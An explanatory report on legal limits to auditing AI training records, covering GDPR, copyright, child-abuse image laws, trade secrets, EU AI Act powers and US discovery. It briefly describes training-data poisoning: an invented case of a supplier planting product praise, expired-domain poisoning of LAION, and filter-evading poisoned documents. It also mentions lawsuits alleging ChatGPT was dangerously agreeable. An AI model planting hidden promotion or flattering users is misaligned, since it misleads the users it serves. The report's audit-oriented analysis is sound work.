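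Training with differential privacy also makes models less accurate. When Zaccour and colleagues used it to train a simple model for the parole predictions, accuracy fell from 67% to between 62% and 64%. They could still audit such models for racial disparities if they had a large and complete sample. Differential privacy therefore makes it harder to trace a behaviour to a record, but auditors can still measure the behaviour.

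### What the GDPR requires of an auditor

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Hong and colleagues point out that this includes information on public websites, whereas California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

Whether a dataset counts as personal data can depend on who holds it, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. In one example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. If the institute has no reasonable way to identify the patients, the records may be anonymous for the institute while remaining personal data for the hospital. But an agency that analyses records on a company's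 behalf has to treat them as personal data if the company can identify the people.

A hired evaluator who works on a developer's instructions may therefore have more duties than an independent researcher with the same files. The GDPR probably applies to both if the files contain ordinary web text, which is full of names. The EDPB also notes that detailed data about individuals are generally easier to re-identify. The guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

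**Lawful basis.** Anyone who decides why and how to use personal data needs one of six lawful bases, which include consent, a legal obligation and legitimate interests. Most AI developers cannot ask everyone on the web for consent, so legitimate interests is the obvious choice for them and for many independent auditors. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. An auditor who wants a full copy of a dataset would have to explain why searching it on the developer's computers would not be enough. People also have a right to object, which is hard to respect when nobody knows whose data a web dataset contains.

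**Sensitive data.** The GDPR prohibits using information about health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and similar subjects unless an exception applies. The EDPB's opinion does not analyse this rule in detail, but it cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the ban covers a whole dataset if it contains even one sensitive item that cannot be separated out when the data is collected. An auditor who copies a large random sample of web pages would almost certainly be in this position. One exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public themselves. It might apply to a blogger's posts about her own illness, but not to a neighbour's post about it.

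Under the data minimisation principle, personal data must be adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. This favours the least detailed form of access that answers the question, such as a noisy count if the auditor already knows the trigger phrase. But the data must also be adequate, and Zaccour and colleagues' results show that reduced data can produce wrong conclusions. The EDPB accepts that checking for bias can justify using personal data if synthetic or anonymous data would not be sufficient. An auditor who has to make that argument can use the Oxford tests as evidence.

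The **right of access** lets people ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and request a copy. This gives them record-level access without an auditor's help, but only to their own data. A developer can look up a user's conversations by account, but may struggle to find one person in trillions of tokens of web text. An auditor who keeps a copy of the records may have to answer the same requests.

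### When the model itself counts as personal data

Many attribution methods need the model's weights, and those may also contain personal data. A model does not store its training text as a list of records, but it can memorise passages and repeat them. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

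- someone extracting personal data about the people in the training set from the model;
- someone obtaining such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

Data protection authorities decide case by case, considering the methods people are reasonably likely to use. They may expect stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use. Passing a test against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks.

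If a model is not anonymous, giving an auditor its weights also transfers personal data. Withholding the training records does not remove the privacy problem if the weights can reproduce some of those records.

Under the opinion, a developer that says its model is anonymous should ideally document the steps it took for each data source, including web addresses, in much more detail than the EU's public summary requires. The EDPB also lists differential privacy among the techniques that authorities should consider, which gives developers a legal reason to use a method that makes attribution harder.

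### Changes to the GDPR under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act has already taken effect, according to Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage*. The part on the GDPR has not, so the current rules still apply.

The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. Data with names replaced by codes would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the people, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains. That would have helped auditors who receive coded records. The data protection authorities opposed the change, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

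On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position, which would keep the definition but add an article on coded data. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that this reflects the Court of Justice's reasoning that the same data can be personal for a developer but not for an independent recipient. The Council's position may therefore help independent auditors almost as much as the Commission's would have.

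The Council would also let organisations refuse access requests made with "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Volunteers who each request their own data for a research project should not fall under that description.

The most disputed change concerns legitimate interests. The Council removed the Commission's AI provision from a draft in May 2026, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports, but its October position includes one again, as Article 88bis. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) that companies would automatically have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* reports that, under the text, developing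 or running an AI system is not a legitimate interest in itself, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data and how it weighed the effects on people. If that is accurate, noyb's "automatically" is too strong. noyb has a stronger point about safeguards, because the right to object that the article mentions already exists, and the Council did not keep the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed.

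It is unclear whether an outside audit would count as developing or running an AI system. Even if it did not, a firmer legal basis for training could make developers less afraid that opening their records would expose them to privacy claims. When Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* reported on the Council's position, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, and the two institutions still have to negotiate the final text.

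### Chat logs

Conversations with chatbots are among the records most useful to an auditor and most revealing about people. Users may describe their health, their work or a family dispute, and they often mention other people who never consented. Some developers, including Anthropic, train on these conversations. According to noyb, Article 88bis would let companies train on chats that people wrote decades ago, without asking them.

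Removing names is a common precaution, and a US court relied on it when it ordered OpenAI to hand over a large sample of ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. But a conversation about a rare illness and a job in a small town can identify someone without a name. The EDPB's draft guidelines define a record as everything in a dataset known to relate to one person, so 300 chats from one account form a single record, though they could be 300 separate records in training. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 per chat would then let that user's data change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^30, which is no protection. A developer that wants to protect users has to group chats by user before it trains the model or publishes a count.

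A developer that shares chats with an auditor must also tell users. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that an organisation collecting personal data directly from people must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. This duty applies when the organisation collects the data, so a developer that expects audits should mention auditors in its privacy notice from the start.

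## When copyright, criminal law and confidentiality forbid handing over records

Personal details are only one reason a developer may be unable to hand over its records. It may have no right to copy a novel or a supplier's set of example answers for anyone else, even if they contain nothing private. Some images are a crime to possess. Publishing totals, such as the number of books or illegal images in a dataset, rarely causes these problems because totals reproduce none of the content.

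### Copying for an audit in the EU

Copyright covers each act of copying separately. A developer that was entitled to copy a web page for training makes a new copy when it sends the page to an auditor, and that copy needs its own permission or legal exception.

EU law has exceptions for text and data mining, which *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Searching a corpus or calculating influence scores should fit that definition. The exceptions are in the part of the directive headed *Measures to Adapt Exceptions and Limitations to the Digital and Cross-Border Environment*. Germany implements Article 3 through section 60d of its Copyright Act, which adds a right to share:

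| | Article 3 | Article 4 | Germany's section 60d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives, for scientific research | Anyone | The same bodies, and individual researchers with non-commercial aims |
| Can rightsholders opt out? | No | Yes | No |
| Keeping copies | As long as research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them | As under Article 3, but not for individual researchers |
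| Sharing copies | Not covered | Not covered | With a defined group doing joint research, and with individuals who check the quality of the research |

The right to keep copies matters because other researchers need the same data to check a result, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* notes. Under Article 3, a university team that downloads web pages and traces a model's behaviour to some of them can store the pages securely so that it can prove the finding later. A company relying on Article 4 would have to delete them once it finishes the analysis.

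Article 3 does not let the team send those pages to anyone else. In Germany, a non-commercial team could give them to a journal's reviewer, who could repeat the search, but it would have to end the reviewer's access after the check. It could not post the pages publicly online. The limits of the German rules have worried digital humanities researchers, and the legal opinion *Text und Data Mining* examines whether researchers may pass on even extracts of a corpus.

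Many auditors will not qualify for the research exception. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not get preferential access to its results. An evaluation institute would fail this test if a developer controlled it and received its results first.

The exception also requires lawful access to the works. Subscriptions, open licences and free availability online all count, and a publisher's terms cannot forbid research mining by someone with that access. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that the requirement can still make the exception unusable. In an audit, for example, a university without a subscription may have no lawful access to a newspaper archive that the developer licensed. If the developer downloaded books from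 a pirate library, the university's access would hardly be lawful either, so the exception is weakest for the records whose origin most needs investigation.

German courts have applied these rules to a large dataset from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes lists of links to images with their captions. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains that LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke to build one of these lists, and he sued. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the court held that a non-commercial association doing AI research can rely on section 60d. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the court also found that an opt-out in plain language was not enough to block mining under the general exception. Kneschke's appeal is pending at the Federal Court of Justice,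 so the ruling could be overturned.

### Fair use in the United States

US law has no equivalent exception for data mining. Judges instead apply fair use, which allows some copying without permission. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

US courts have not settled how this applies to AI training, and their rulings differ, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), which covers events up to 5 November. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers. One found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. The other ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would harm the market for their books, but warned that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026, in the first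 appellate ruling on the question, the Third Circuit held that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters. The court noted that ROSS's tool could not generate text, which set the case apart from those about chatbots. OpenAI has asked a New York court to rule that its own training was fair use.

These cases matter to auditors mainly because the courts judged other acts separately from training. The judge in Anthropic's case did not excuse the company for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that he treated keeping books for unspecified future use as a different purpose from training. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports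 that the authors suing Meta can still pursue a claim that it uploaded books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually send pieces of it to others. That claim is the closest parallel to a developer sending its dataset to an outsider.

None of these rulings concerned an audit. An auditor would have better arguments than ROSS, which built a rival to Thomson Reuters' own service, because searching novels for the source of a model's behaviour doesn't give readers a substitute for the novels.

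Two parts of the ROSS decision could still be used against an auditor. ROSS argued that it had copied only a small fraction of Thomson Reuters' collection, but the court rejected this because each summary had its own copyright, according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. By the same reasoning, a sample of 4,000 web pages would contain thousands of separately protected works. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* also quotes the court as writing, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." A publisher could make the same argument against an auditor who took a copy home when a search on the developer's computers would have given the same answer.

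### Books3 and the open datasets that followed

Books3 was a collection of nearly 200,000 plain-text books, taken from a pirate library and shared without the right to do so. In 2020 EleutherAI included it in the Pile, an open training set, and Meta later used Books3 to train its first Llama model. Because Books3 was public, authors could learn that their books were in it. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, had the main copy taken offline. Anyone now studying a model trained on the Pile must do without Books3 or find an unofficial copy.

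Some open projects, such as LAION, now publish links instead of copies. This avoids distributing the works, but the builder still has to download them, as Kneschke's case shows, and so does any auditor who wants to see them. Links also stop working. When David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION's main dataset, about 30% of the links he checked were dead.

An attacker can also buy an expired web address and put a different picture there. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that someone could have controlled 0.01% of an earlier LAION dataset in this way for $60. After that study, LAION computed a fingerprint of every picture, so anyone who downloads the pictures can now discard those that no longer match their fingerprints.

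An open licence on a dataset does not necessarily cover the records in it. LAION releases its list under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, which can cover only what LAION itself made and gives no rights to the pictures. Likewise, an open licence on a collection of web pages gives no rights to the pages unless the people who wrote them also agreed.

Projects can avoid the problem by collecting only works that are already free to share. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners did this with the Common Pile, a collection of 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. An auditor can copy it, publish extracts and pass it on, subject to conditions such as naming the author. The team trained two 7-billion-weight models on it and found them competitive with Meta's first two Llama models of that size. But the Common Pile leaves out most of the modern web, and projects that collect openly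 licensed text still have to trust that whoever attached the licence had the right to do so.

### How Stanford searched LAION-5B without looking

Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion image links. People in the field had long suspected that some of its links led to images of child sexual abuse, but nobody had measured this, partly because of the law. Thiel explains in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that researchers in the US may not look for such images and must report any they come across.

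His team therefore designed a search in which it never saw or stored a picture:

1. It used the dataset's own scores and captions to choose the entries most likely to be a problem.
2. It sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
3. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully look at such images. They confirmed real matches and removed mistakes.
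4. It used the confirmed matches to choose further entries for checking, and a classifier to look for images that were not yet on any list.
5. It compared exact fingerprints in LAION's published data with a list held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such images.

The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The team reported the links to child-protection organisations, which began having the pictures removed.

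Anyone who had downloaded every picture on the list, including an auditor, would almost certainly have held illegal images without knowing it. Few auditors would want to take that risk while the law is unclear. Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was sure how it applies to a few thousand such files among billions, because it mostly concerns people who collect them on purpose.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, but correcting it was difficult because public datasets usually come with a record of changes. If LAION had removed only the suspect links, that record would have shown people where to find abuse images.

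The cleaned version, which LAION (2024) announced that August, deals with this by removing far more entries than necessary. Child-protection groups in Britain and Canada supplied 16 million fingerprints, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with the list without opening any links and found 2,236 matches. It then removed about 65 million entries in all, so roughly one in 29,000 of the removed links is suspect. The remaining list has 5.5 billion entries, and users must give their affiliation to download it.

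LAION says its count refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. Thiel had guessed that the true number was two to five times what he found. LAION's figure covers only images that the child-protection groups or Thiel had already flagged, and the fingerprints it used match only exact copies, so the dataset may have contained more. If LAION's figure is right, a random sample of 4,000 entries would have had about a 0.15% chance of including at least one such link.

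LAION also objected to learning of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. An auditor who finds illegal material needs an agreed way to tell the dataset's owner quickly, besides reporting it to the authorities.

### Amazon's reports of suspected abuse images

Several developers run the same search on private data. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, up from 67,000 the year before. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Amazon scanned its training data for matches with known abuse images and removed them before training. Google and OpenAI also found and reported suspected images. Meta would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training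 data.

Amazon gave NCMEC almost no information about where the images it reported came from, saying it did not have that information because of how it sourced the data. NCMEC therefore could not trace the images or have them taken down, and called the reports "inactionable". Other companies sent far fewer reports, but theirs were more useful because they included details of the source. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the web address and collection date of each item, and keeping that log after deleting the item.

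The episode also shows how a total can mislead when nobody can examine the records behind it. NCMEC's form has one box for "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. Newspapers and politicians took this as evidence of a huge number of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Many may not have concerned abuse images at all, because Amazon deliberately used loose matching that produced a high percentage of false positives. The mistake lasted six months, and NCMEC could not have corrected it from the reports, since they included neither the pictures nor their fingerprints.

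### A British defence for authorised testers

The UK has begun to change its law for people who test AI systems. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce child abuse images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried, so they could not tell when a safeguard had failed.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Home Secretary create a defence for authorised testers through regulations that Parliament approves. The defence can apply to a long list of offences, including possessing indecent photographs of children. The government can attach conditions, make breaching them a crime and charge fees. The section protects no one without those regulations.

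Its wording also fits models better than datasets. It covers work done in the course of, or in connection with, testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it to do so. An auditor who found that an image generator could produce illegal pictures might argue that searching its training data for the cause was connected with the test. An auditor checking a dataset before anyone had trained a model on it would have a weaker claim. Unless the regulations resolve this, such an auditor should work as Thiel did, with fingerprints and an organisation that may lawfully view the material.

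### What counts as a trade secret

Developers can often waive confidentiality, unlike restrictions under copyright and criminal law. EU and US law define a trade secret in similar terms, as information that people in the field do not generally know and cannot easily get, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect.

A public web page fails the first condition because anyone can read it, but a selection of public pages can qualify. The EU definition includes information whose parts are all public if the way they are put together is secret. For example, a developer might keep only forum posts above a certain quality score, repeat maths pages three times and make code a tenth of the total. Rivals could not learn this from the web, and knowing it might save them months of experiments. The judge in xAI's case against California accepted in principle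 that such a mix could be a trade secret.

For privacy and copyright, totals are safer to disclose than records, but for trade secrets the reverse can be true. The exact share of each source may be the most valuable fact in the dataset, while a rival would learn little from a thousand of its web pages picked at random. A developer commits no offence by publishing its own trade secret, but it permanently loses the legal protection. Showing the secret to an auditor who has promised confidentiality does not end that protection.

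Trade-secret law also normally lets anyone study a product on public sale, so an auditor can test a released model to estimate the mix of its training data, though the developer's terms of use may forbid the tests. EU law protects people who disclose a trade secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

### Licence contracts and dangerous records

A developer cannot waive confidentiality that it owes to someone else. Publishers and data suppliers often license material on condition that the developer does not pass it on, and they may want the price and terms kept private too. In the invented Norvane case, the supplier that planted praise for the kettles could have sold its example answers under such a contract. The developer would then need the supplier's consent to show them to an outside auditor, and the supplier would have good reason to refuse. The simplest solution is to agree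 at the time of purchase that the developer may show the data to auditors who accept the same duty of confidentiality. Without such a clause, the developer can still search the records itself and report counts, if the contract allows it.

Some records are dangerous to circulate even if nobody can claim them as confidential. A developer that removes texts on making biological weapons from its training data creates a file of those texts, already sorted by subject. An auditor needs that file to check whether the filter worked. Rollouts from computer security training may contain working attacks on flaws in real software that its makers have not yet fixed. Filtering rules are also sensitive, because someone who knows them can write poisoned documents that pass the filter.

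Security is a weak reason to withhold most pretraining text from an auditor, because that text is on the public web and much of it is in Common Crawl. It is a much stronger reason to withhold material that the developer has collected, sorted or generated itself. That material is a small part of the data, so a developer can keep it out of general circulation and still open the rest.

### Secrecy as protection against lawsuits

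Copyright liability also gives developers a motive for secrecy. Anthropic's settlement covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each. If an auditor found that a developer had kept 100,000 pirated books, claims at that rate would total about $300 million. A jury could award much more, since US law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. A company at risk of such claims has reason to call its list of sources a trade secret, even if competitors would learn nothing from it.

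The law gives open projects little reward for their openness. Kneschke could sue LAION, and Thiel could search its data, because LAION had published the list. Thiel said his study was possible only because of this openness, and that he suspected closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. He also told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had come with less information about their training data.

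It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer refuses access because it fears competitors or lawsuits, but the kind of access it refuses is some evidence. Fear of competitors is a good reason not to publish a list of sources, but a weaker reason to turn away an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and works on the developer's own computers, although some auditors do leak information or change employers. Fear of lawsuits is just as strong a reason to turn away that auditor, because a court can order them to testify about what they saw despite the agreement.

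## Which regulators and courts can demand the records

A developer can refuse an independent auditor without giving a reason, but it must show its records to a regulator or court with the legal power to see them. Of the several such powers, the one that mentions training data most clearly covers only certain uses of AI and has no practical effect until December 2027.

| Power | Who can use it | What it reaches | In effect |
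|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74(12) | National market surveillance authorities | Training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Private bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale | The same data | From December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents and information about a general-purpose model, and access to the model | Since August 2026 |
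| AI Act, Article 75a | The AI Office | Data of companies whose AI systems run on their own models | Since July 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data protection authorities | Personal data and related information | Since May 2018 |
| US civil discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Evidence relevant to the claims | Long established |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems, such as software used in hiring, education, credit assessment or policing, and others are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

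The national bodies that check products against EU rules, called market surveillance authorities, will enforce most of these duties. The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives the legal text, which requires developers to grant the authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' tasks. The authorities can request source code only if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

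An authority investigating a hiring tool that rejects too many women could therefore search the CVs used to train it, draw its own random sample and measure how women are represented. Tracing the bias to particular records would be harder, because Article 74 does not mention the model's weights or checkpoints.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, private certifiers known as notified bodies have full access to the datasets, and can also examine the trained model if all other reasonable means of checking have failed. If the data don't meet the legal requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again. But notified bodies mainly examine biometric systems and regulated products. Developers of hiring, education and credit software assess their own systems, so no outsider sees the records before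 sale.

Authorities cannot yet use these rights under Article 74 because the EU has postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, though not Article 74 itself. Those rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the amending text as published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

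A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its developer substantially changes it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that launched a hiring tool in November 2027 and left its design alone could therefore never have to give regulators access to the training data under Article 74(12). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank.

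### Do the EU's powers over chatbots cover training records?

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under different articles of the Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The documentation describes the data, including where they came from, how the developer filtered them and how many items there are, but does not contain the records.

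The AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. *Article 92* allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, list access to the weights, to the computers that run the model and to its internal state during use. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

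None of these provisions mentions training data, and lawyers could argue the point either way.

The case for including records is that the list of access types is not exhaustive, and may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". Some employees can search the training data, so an evaluator with the same permissions could too. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to this phrase in the draft because it makes the regulator's access depend on each company's internal arrangements. The Commission kept the phrase in the final text, which also requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

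The argument against this reading is that Article 92 gives access to a model, and the training records are not part of the finished model. Legislators named training data in Article 74 and Annex VII, so leaving it out of Article 92 looks deliberate. Legal commentary also tends towards the narrower reading. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports among the things the AI Office can demand, but not the records themselves.

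The narrower reading seems more likely to hold if the Commission seeks to browse or copy a whole dataset. A demand for specific facts about the records, such as how many documents came from one supplier, falls well within Article 91 if the Commission needs the answer to assess compliance. No one can be sure until a developer refuses a demand and takes the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

Most attribution methods need both the training records and the model's weights, but neither national authorities nor the AI Office will have a clear right to both. National authorities will have a clear right to the records of high-risk systems but no express right to the weights. The AI Office has a clear right to the weights of general-purpose models, but its right to the records is doubtful.

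### Inspections by the AI Office

The EU gave the AI Office another way to obtain records when it amended the Act in July 2026. The Office now has sole responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It has all the powers of a national authority over these systems, including the right to training data if a system is high-risk.

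According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page, inspectors can enter business premises, examine "books, data and other material", take copies and seal records. They can also order a company to retain data. Companies that obstruct an inspection face penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

These inspection powers extend beyond high-risk systems, unlike the right in Article 74(12). But the data must be relevant to a duty under the Act, and developers of chatbots that are not high-risk have few duties. They must tell users that they are talking to a machine and mark synthetic content. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that create child abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. An inspector investigating an image generator under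 that ban would have good reason to ask about its training images.

In the invented Norvane case, the inspectors would have trouble getting started, because recommending one brand of kettle does not obviously breach the AI Act, whatever caused the recommendation. Hidden advertising is a matter for consumer protection authorities, which have their own powers to demand data about a suspected infringement.

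Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and many developers keep their data in the United States. The AI Office cannot send staff to seal servers there, but it can inspect remotely and demand information by formal decision, with fines for refusal.

The AI Office's power to order retention matters most for rollouts, which developers may delete. An order would preserve only the rollouts that still exist when it arrives and any the company generates afterwards, so the AI Office would have to act before the usual deletion date.

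The AI Office also has few staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, included a set sent to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, these requests covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release.

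### Data protection authorities and the US trade regulator

The GDPR gives data protection authorities a broader right of access than the AI Act provides. Under Article 58, they can obtain all the personal data and information they need from a company, and enter its premises to examine its equipment. This right covers user chats, most pretraining sets and many example answers. It already applies to general-purpose models, before the high-risk rules take effect.

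A data protection authority's purpose is limited to protecting personal data. It can investigate whether a developer had a lawful basis for using someone's medical history, or why a chatbot invents accusations about a real person. It would have no reason to investigate behaviour unrelated to personal data, such as why a chatbot often mentions goblins.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices. It sent OpenAI such a demand in July 2023, with questions about how the company had obtained its training data. The agency does not normally publish what it receives.

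### What officials must keep secret

Anyone who helps apply the AI Act must keep what they learn confidential, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* extends this duty to trade secrets, intellectual property and national security. Article 78 makes the duty binding and requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it against theft and delete it once it is no longer needed. A national authority that examined a hiring tool's training data could not pass the records to a rejected applicant, a journalist or a university.

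Outside experts hired by the Commission accept the same duty and must have adequate security. The Commission checks their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that this check was too weak, and recommended barring experts from working for a developer for 12 months after their appointment ends. Such a ban would matter more for records than for test results, because an expert who has seen how a company mixes its data takes that knowledge to their next employer.

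Uuk also objected that the draft rules did not require the Commission to publish any findings, even in redacted form. For AI systems it supervises, however, the AI Office must publish decisions that find a breach or make a company's commitments binding, including their main content and any penalties.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that the confidentiality rule in Article 78 restricts what officials pass on but does not excuse a developer from its own duties to publish. Article 78 also incorporates the exceptions in EU trade-secret law, such as the one for exposing wrongdoing. Margoni and King doubt that large collections of public web pages qualify as trade secrets, though they accept that a private set of annotated medical images might.

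In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring company had refused to explain a customer's score because its method was secret. The Court of Justice held that a company cannot decide this itself and must show the disputed information to a court or authority, which weighs secrecy against the customer's rights. Margoni and King's main proposal is to use the same procedure for AI. The developer would have to justify secrecy, and the authority would have to give reasons that a court can review. An independent official would then at least have seen what the developer withheld from the public.

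### How plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's training data

As far as is publicly known, outsiders have seen more of commercial developers' training data through US lawsuits than through any regulator. This is because US lawsuits include discovery, a stage before trial when each side can demand evidence that is relevant to the claims and proportionate to what is at stake.

Authors who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed on inspection rules with the company in September 2024. Their lawyers and experts could examine the training data at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco under these conditions:

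- The data were on a secured computer with no internet connection or link to unauthorised devices.
- Visitors showed identification, signed a log and accepted a confidentiality agreement.
- Phones, cameras and personal computers stayed outside the room.
- Visitors could take notes but could not copy any training data into them.

The New York Times and the Daily News, which had brought separate suits, searched differently, using two virtual machines (simulated computers running on larger ones) that OpenAI provided. In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers wrote that their team had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month.

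On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results saved on one of the machines. The company recovered much of the material, but not the original folder structure or file names. The lawyers told the court that they could no longer use the recovered files to determine where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles, and that they had to redo a week of work. They did not think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI replied that a settings change the newspapers had requested caused the problem, and that the newspapers had saved results on a drive meant for temporary files.

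Neither side disputed that the searchers had depended on a machine that OpenAI controlled and could change. A backup held by the court or a neutral expert would have prevented the loss without giving the newspapers a copy of the training data. The lawyers instead argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own datasets. That would have been faster, but the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI's results.

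### What the searches look for

A copyright plaintiff has to show that the developer copied a work, but not that the copy changed the model's behaviour, so the lawyers don't need influence scores or retraining tests. They search for web addresses and distinctive passages, count the copies and look for their source, which may be a subscription archive or a pirate library. They also look for signs that the developer removed bylines and copyright notices, which can be a separate violation of US law.

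A search can find only what the company has kept. OpenAI told the court that in 2022, before the first of these suits, it had deleted two collections of books, Books1 and Books2.

Lawsuits about harm could reveal more than copyright cases about how a model learned its behaviour. Some families have sued OpenAI over relatives' suicides, arguing that its design choices made ChatGPT dangerously agreeable. Their lawyers therefore have reason to request preference pairs, rollouts and reward rules, which are of little use in a copyright case. A judge would still have to decide whether the request was proportionate.

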